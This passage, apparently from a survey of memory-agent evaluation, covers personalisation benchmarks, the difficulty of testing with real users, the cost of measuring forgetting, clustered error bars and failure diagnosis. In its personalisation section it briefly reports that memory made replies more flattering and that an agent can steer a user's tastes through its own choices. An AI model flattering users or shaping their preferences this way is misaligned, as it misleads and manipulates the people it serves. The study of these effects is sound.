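How a simulated user answers questions can also change the apparent gain from memory. Suppose an agent with memory gets 80% of orders right. Without memory, it gets 75% right by asking a cooperative customer what they like, but only 20% right if the customer always says "you decide". The gain from memory is 5 points with the first customer and 60 with the second. VitaBench 2.0 uses the second kind, so its results would overstate how much memory helps people who answer questions. If the customer volunteered every preference at the start, memory would appear to add almost nothing.

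### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

An agent can also remember a preference correctly but apply it at the wrong time. AdaptArena gives a rough measure of the effect. Gemini 3 Pro completed 82.9% of tasks when told only the relevant preference, but 68.3% when given the user's whole list. In one example, an agent with the whole list was looking for blue cheese and correctly applied the user's preference for European cheese. It then applied an unrelated sorting preference, which reordered the products and led to the wrong answer. Agents with the whole list also overlooked relevant preferences, such as one for gaming products when choosing a mouse, so misapplied preferences probably explain only part of the 14.6-point drop.

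*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether a system avoids inappropriate personalisation. It checks whether the system keeps bringing up the same preferences, raises private details in the wrong setting, or personalises answers to requests that don't call for it. For instance, a hotel recommendation shouldn't mention that the user once looked into facial surgery.

*OP-Bench* (2026) traces the problem partly to memory systems that retrieve something even when nothing they hold is relevant. It also reports that models attended more to retrieved memories than to the user's question, but this is weaker evidence of a cause because attention scores don't reliably show why a model gave a particular answer. Replies also became more flattering with memory, and replies to related questions became more alike.

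Benchmarks can encourage agents to apply a user's preferences where they aren't relevant. Every AdaptArena task depends on a stored preference, so an agent is never right to ignore its memory completely. A better mix of tasks would include requests where the user's tastes don't matter, such as ordering lunch for a visitor with different dietary needs.

### Why real users are hard to test on

Shin and colleagues say that in the ideal test, an agent would get to know a real user over a long period and then take on new tasks for them. They rejected it because it would be expensive and hard to repeat, since no two users would have the same interactions.

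Real users also can't be reset to the same starting point, which a comparison of stateful and stateless runs requires. After a month with one agent, a user remembers that month and may have learned to word requests better. Researchers can give different agents to different people, but then differences between the people add noise. If satisfaction ratings vary by about one point from person to person, a study would need around 175 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference, the size that Hossain and colleagues found between CAPTURE and StateMem.

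The agent's suggestions also affect what the user wants. Suppose someone likes Thai and Indian food equally, and their agent orders whichever appears more often in its records. After one Thai meal, it will order Thai every time. Ten meals later, the records look like evidence of a strong preference that the user didn't have at the start. By then, the user may have come to prefer Thai food because the agent kept ordering it. To distinguish preferences the agent created from those the user already had, researchers would need a comparison group whose agent doesn't steer them. The neutral assistant in Hossain and colleagues' study and the prepared records in VitaBench 2.0 both exclude this feedback between agent and user, so neither study can measure it.

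Privacy makes such studies harder to run and to repeat. A history that is useful to a personal agent can include addresses, purchases, illnesses and messages from other people. Chen and colleagues could publish their customers' home addresses and medical conditions because the customers are fictional. Researchers often couldn't share real histories, so others would be unable to check their results against the data. People who agree to take part may also be less concerned about privacy than most users. CAPTURE stores its records locally under pseudonyms and lets users inspect, change or delete any entry. These protections are sensible, but a participant who deletes a memory halfway through a study changes what the study is measuring.

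People may be satisfied with an agent that hasn't helped them. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that had failed the automatic check. The check was probably too strict in some of these cases, but in others the customer may not have known that the agent had made the wrong change to their order. People also judged a third of the conversations that passed the check to be failures or only partial successes.

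Long-term benefit is harder still to measure. Someone trying to save money may give high ratings to an agent that remembers their favourite takeaway and orders it every night, even as their savings shrink. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people at the start what they hoped to achieve and check their progress months later. Chen and colleagues leave open-ended measures of satisfaction out of their benchmark. Hossain and colleagues measure satisfaction with individual replies, and warn that a system built to please its user can reinforce harmful inclinations.

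## Why these settings are harder to evaluate than a bounded suite

A tester running MultiAgentBench can reset everything and start again. In the other three settings, something important usually can't be reset. The web changes, a dropped cup breaks, and a person remembers the last attempt. The web search times in this table come from He and colleagues' runs with GPT-5-mini.

| Setting | Can testers reset the world? | Who knows the right answer? | Does the agent gather its own experience? | What drifts? | What does one repetition cost? |
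|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiAgentBench | Yes, before every task | A rule for database tasks, an LLM judge for research and coding | Yes, if the tasks run as a stream | Nothing | One run per task, all at once if memory is off |
| Web search | Only in a saved copy | The question's author, or nobody until the event happens | Usually | Facts, page layouts, and whatever the agent changes | 1 to 4 minutes per sub-question; $50 to $150 for some replays of three months of news |
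| Embodied control | Yes in a simulator, roughly and by hand in a real home | The simulator, or a person watching | In some tests; others supply the history | Where things are, as residents move them | Often over 2,000 steps for one long simulated task |
| Personalisation | Yes with a simulated user, no with a person | The script, or only the user | Rarely | Tastes and circumstances, partly because of the agent | Two to three weeks for a small study with people |

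Simulation changes most of the difficult answers in the second column to "yes", but it raises doubts about how closely a simulated user resembles a real one.

The embodied and personal benchmarks also tend to offer either self-gathered experience, as LongAct does, or drift, as WorldLines and VitaBench 2.0 do, but not both. The two are hard to combine because drift tests memory only if it makes one of the agent's memories false. Moving mugs, for example, doesn't test the memory of a robot that never found them. When an agent explores freely, the designers can't know what it will remember, so they can't be sure a change will test its memory.

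### What it costs to measure forgetting

Suppose testers measure forgetting in full, by re-testing every task seen so far after each of 100 tasks. There is one task to test after the first, two after the second, and so on:

1 + 2 + … + 100 = (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050 runs

A single pass takes 100 runs. The earlier figure of 1,600 runs for 40 tasks also counted tests of tasks that the agent had not yet reached. At an assumed two minutes a run, the full measurement takes about seven days and the single pass just over three hours. Two minutes is realistic for a web agent. Across MemoryArena's five domains, He and colleagues' retrieval and dedicated memory systems averaged between 90 and 133 seconds per session.

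The cost grows in the same proportion. Asawa and colleagues paid about $30 to run Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history through 301 tasks, or 10 cents a task. At that price, 100 runs cost $10 and 5,050 runs cost about $510. Doing the 5,050 runs for each of five task orders would cost $2,550 and take 35 days, and doubling the length of the stream would roughly quadruple both figures.

The re-tests don't depend on one another, so testers can finish sooner by copying the agent's memory after each task and running the re-tests on many machines at once. The total cost stays the same, and the method works only where testers can also copy the environment. With one robot arm or one user, the re-tests have to run one at a time.

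A probe task takes much less time to run. Yang and colleagues repeated theirs every six to 12 tasks, so each stream needed fewer than 120 runs, or about four hours at two minutes each. They used the time saved to repeat the experiment. For each kind of history, they put each memory system through 50 sequences five times, which took nearly 30,000 runs per system.

Within one sequence, though, a single probe tracks only one ability. The agent may keep that ability and lose ten others, or lose it and recover before the next check. Ten probes, each repeated every ten tasks, would cover more and need only 200 runs.

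The probe must also not change the setting it tests. This is easy to arrange with coding tasks, but if a robot asks a resident about the same mug a dozen times, the resident will notice and may start leaving the mug somewhere convenient.

Some evaluations save further effort by asking questions instead of setting tasks. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) asked questions at ten checkpoints over 50 sessions, then tested the same facts through requests such as drafting an email to "my gym". Accuracy was lower on the requests across the memory systems tested. Questions probably make memory look better than it would be in use, because they identify the fact to recall, whereas an agent handling a request must work out which facts it needs.

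A stream can also include its own re-tests. In Asawa and colleagues' poker stream, an opponent who calls every bet plays hands 1 to 20 and returns for hands 51 to 60, so the schedule tests retention without a separate test. They also separated the gain on the first task after each change of stage, which has to come from older experience, from the gain on the tasks that follow. GPT-5.4 with full history had one of the highest overall gains but almost no gain on those first tasks. This measure is noisy, however, because a stream has only a few changes of stage.

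### A hundred tasks in one order are one history

The usual error bar for a benchmark score assumes that the tasks are independent. In a stream they aren't, because the agent carries its memory from one task to the next. If it stores a bad lesson at task 3, it may fail tasks 10, 40 and 70 for the same reason. Ding and colleagues argue that long-running agents in general are scored on a chain of dependent decisions, where one contaminated fact can affect everything after it.

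In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) addresses a simpler form of the problem, in which several questions share a reading passage, by treating each passage as a cluster and correcting the standard error for the correlation within it. The corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one on the reading test DROP, but only 10% larger on another, RACE-H. If the scores in a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation.

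Miller doesn't discuss agents with memory, but the reasoning carries over if we treat each stream as a cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a study of the values that language models express, gives a standard formula from survey sampling for how much clustering inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of tasks in the stream and ρ is the average correlation between two tasks that share a history. For an agent that succeeds on 70% of 100 tasks, the error bar depends on ρ as follows:

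| Correlation between tasks | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 50 | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 17 | 11.2 |
| 0.20 | 21 | 5 | 20.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 45.8 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice, more than doubles the error. The estimate of 4.6 points given earlier for Wu and colleagues' database tasks is therefore probably too low. (Dependence can also work the other way. If each failure teaches the agent something that prevents the next one, the ordinary error bar is too wide.)

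Testers can't tell from a single stream which row applies. Miller's clustered formula for comparing two systems adds up how far each task's difference lies from the average difference. With only one cluster, those deviations cancel and the formula gives a standard error of zero. This is obviously wrong, and it happens because one history contains no information about how a second would have turned out.

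Subtracting the stateless score, the kind of paired comparison Miller recommends, doesn't solve this problem because the stateful half still comes from one history. It is safer to calculate one mean gain per stream and compare the streams. If five orders of the same tasks produce gains of 6, 1, 9, −2 and 6 points, the average is 4 and the standard error is about 2. The usual rule of 1.96 standard errors gives a range from 0.1 to 7.9, which suggests a real gain, but the wider rule for only five observations gives −1.5 to 9.5, which includes zero.

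The standard methods are less reliable when there are few streams. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for corrected error bars, which tend to be too narrow with fewer. Yang and colleagues meet that minimum with 50 sequences, while Asawa and colleagues have only five runs per stream. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the ordinary formulas on small samples and suggests a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly.

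Running a new task order is more useful than repeating an old one. Repeats average out the model's random variation, but not the variation due to order. If the two are equally large, running 20 orders once each gives a standard error a little over half that of running four orders five times each, for the same number of runs. A few exact repeats are still useful because testers can't separate the two sources of variation without them.

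Reordering tasks is also harder outside a bounded suite. MultiAgentBench's tasks work in any order, but news articles follow a sequence of dates, and a mug has to go into the dishwasher before it can come out. Even where testers can shuffle events, the results show only how the agent handles the same events in a different order. To learn how it handles other homes or other people, testers need to include more of them.

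By this standard, MemoryArena's short chains have an advantage. Each of its 221 search chains starts with an empty memory, so together they provide 221 separate histories, while Wu and colleagues' 100 database tasks provide only one for each combination of memory system and model. However, MemoryArena's chains are too short to show much learning.

### Five reasons a robot can fail to bring a mug

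Suppose someone asks a household robot for the orange mug, which is in the dishwasher, and it comes back with nothing. There are at least five possible causes:

- It never saw the evidence, because it was in another room when Alice loaded the dishwasher.
- It saw her do it but never stored the detail, and its note says only "Alice tidied up".
- It stored the detail but didn't retrieve it, because older notes about the mug cupboard ranked higher.
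- It retrieved the right note, ignored it and went to the cupboard.
- It went to the dishwasher and couldn't grip the mug.

The score is the same in all five cases, but each calls for a different repair. To tell them apart, testers can repeat the task from the same starting point and give the robot a little more help each time. The success rates here are invented:

| What the robot gets | Success | Rise | Cause of the failures that this removes |
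|---|---|---|---|
| Its own memory, as usual | 20% | – | – |
| The right note from its own store, if there is one | 35% | 15 | Not retrieved |
| Perfect memory: its original observation of the mug, if it had one | 50% | 15 | Never stored |
| The evidence, whether or not it was there to see it | 60% | 10 | Never seen |
| The correct action, with nothing left to decide | 80% | 20 | Ignored |

The remaining 20% are failures of action.

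Zhu and colleagues ran the middle of this ladder on ten memory systems. They compared a normal run with one that had perfect retrieval from the agent's own store and one that received the original evidence:

retrieval error = score with perfect retrieval − normal score

storage error = score with original evidence − score with perfect retrieval

use error = 1 − score with original evidence

Their perfect retrieval also returned competing records, such as another person's budget, without marking which was correct. An extract containing only the answer would make the agent's job unrealistically easy. They say the result points to a likely stage, not an exact division of causes. Their histories always contained the evidence and their agents answered in words, so the first and last causes in the mug example couldn't arise.

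Different systems failed at different stages. With GPT-4o-mini, a memory that kept rewriting a summary had lost 88% of the facts by the last session. Plain retrieval lost none, but its accuracy on stored facts fell by 37 points as similar records accumulated. With the newer GPT-6 Luna, the summary memory lost 56% of the facts, while retrieval accuracy still fell by 37 points. A better model writes better summaries, but it doesn't improve the search, as MemoryArena's shopping tasks also showed.

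*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) used nearly the same three runs over 48 histories, and averaged the results within each history first so that no history was counted more than once. Retrieval accounted for 81% of the loss in a retrieval system and 6% of the loss with written notes.

Many studies skip the extra runs and sort failures by what was in the prompt. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), three memory systems made 61% to 62% of their errors after retrieving the right memory. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) also separates failures to use retrieved evidence from wrong tool choices, and found that failures to retrieve were still the largest group. Sorting failures this way shows only whether the evidence reached the prompt. An agent with the right memory in its prompt may have failed for an unrelated reason.

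*EvalMem* (2026) first checks whether a fact was stored, and counts a retrieval failure only if it was. Otherwise, one early mistake would be counted several times.

Comparing against the stateless run helps with the fourth cause. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) classes a memory as ignored if the answer is the same with and without it. This label is a little too broad, because a memory can also confirm what the model would have guessed without it.

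Some commercial memory systems don't let testers see what they store. For these, *MemDerive* (2026) suggests asking the system directly for the missing fact. If the robot can say where the orange mug is but still goes to the wrong place when asked to fetch it, it has the fact but failed to use it. Testers should ask a copy of the system, because the system might store the question as a memory.

It is much easier to specify a perfect memory for facts than for skills. He et al. point out that nobody can easily say what perfect memory would contain when success depends on know-how from earlier attempts. Anyone can write down where a mug is, but it's far less clear what the ideal note on pouring tea would say. A run with "perfect" memory of a skill may therefore have only a slightly better memory than usual.

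The ladder also requires many runs. Twenty attempts on each of its five rungs take 100 runs for one request, and a 15-point rise would still be about the size of its own standard error. Testers would have to pool many requests, each started from a saved copy of the home. On the live web, the page may change between one rung and the next. With a real user, the top rung may be impossible because nobody can supply the correct action if the user doesn't yet know what they want.

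### Staying with bounded suites

These difficulties are a good reason to do most of the research in bounded suites, which are cheap and repeatable and produce results that other researchers can check. Bounded suites can also measure learning if their tasks share a hidden structure, as in Asawa and colleagues' streams, which cost $8 to $63 a pass.

In a closed world, the designers can work out how much there was to learn. For the poker stream, Asawa and colleagues simulated an expert who knew each opponent's strategy. The expert won 9.49 big blinds a hand, while the best agent won 2.9. Nobody could calculate the equivalent figure for a personal assistant, because that would require knowing how well a perfect assistant could serve its user.

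They also defend the modest length of their streams, since longer ones cost more and are harder to validate. Even at this length, their expert reviewers spent about two hours each on every round. Tasks that depend on one another can take even longer to prepare. A specialist spent eight to ten hours on each of MemoryArena's mathematics and physics problems.

A bounded suite leaves out unplanned change, physical error and real people. Huang and colleagues criticise most evaluations for using short, isolated tasks with rules set in advance. Hidden structure solves the isolation, but the rules are still predetermined. When the database in Continual Learning Bench migrates, someone has already decided which columns will mislead the agent and made sure that it can find the new ones, but a real migration doesn't guarantee that it can.

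Ding and colleagues add that even realistic action suites reset the user's identity, consent and permissions before each task. Such a suite can check whether an agent placed the right order, but not whether it stops using a saved card after the user withdraws permission.

The objection is correct that bounded suites aren't enough on their own, but they are still worth using first. An agent that can't learn a few odd column names over 40 questions is unlikely to do better at kitchen tasks, and running the suite costs only a few dollars. Success in the suite is much weaker evidence of how an agent will do elsewhere, because the difficulties it leaves out could easily be the ones that matter most.

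Testers can record changes in the world and replay them in a repeatable test. FutureSim does this with real news. Researchers could do the same for a home by logging what the residents move over a month and replaying it in a simulator. Replay is poorly suited to physical error and people's reactions, because both depend on what the agent does. For example, a recording of someone living with one robot doesn't show how they would have responded to another.
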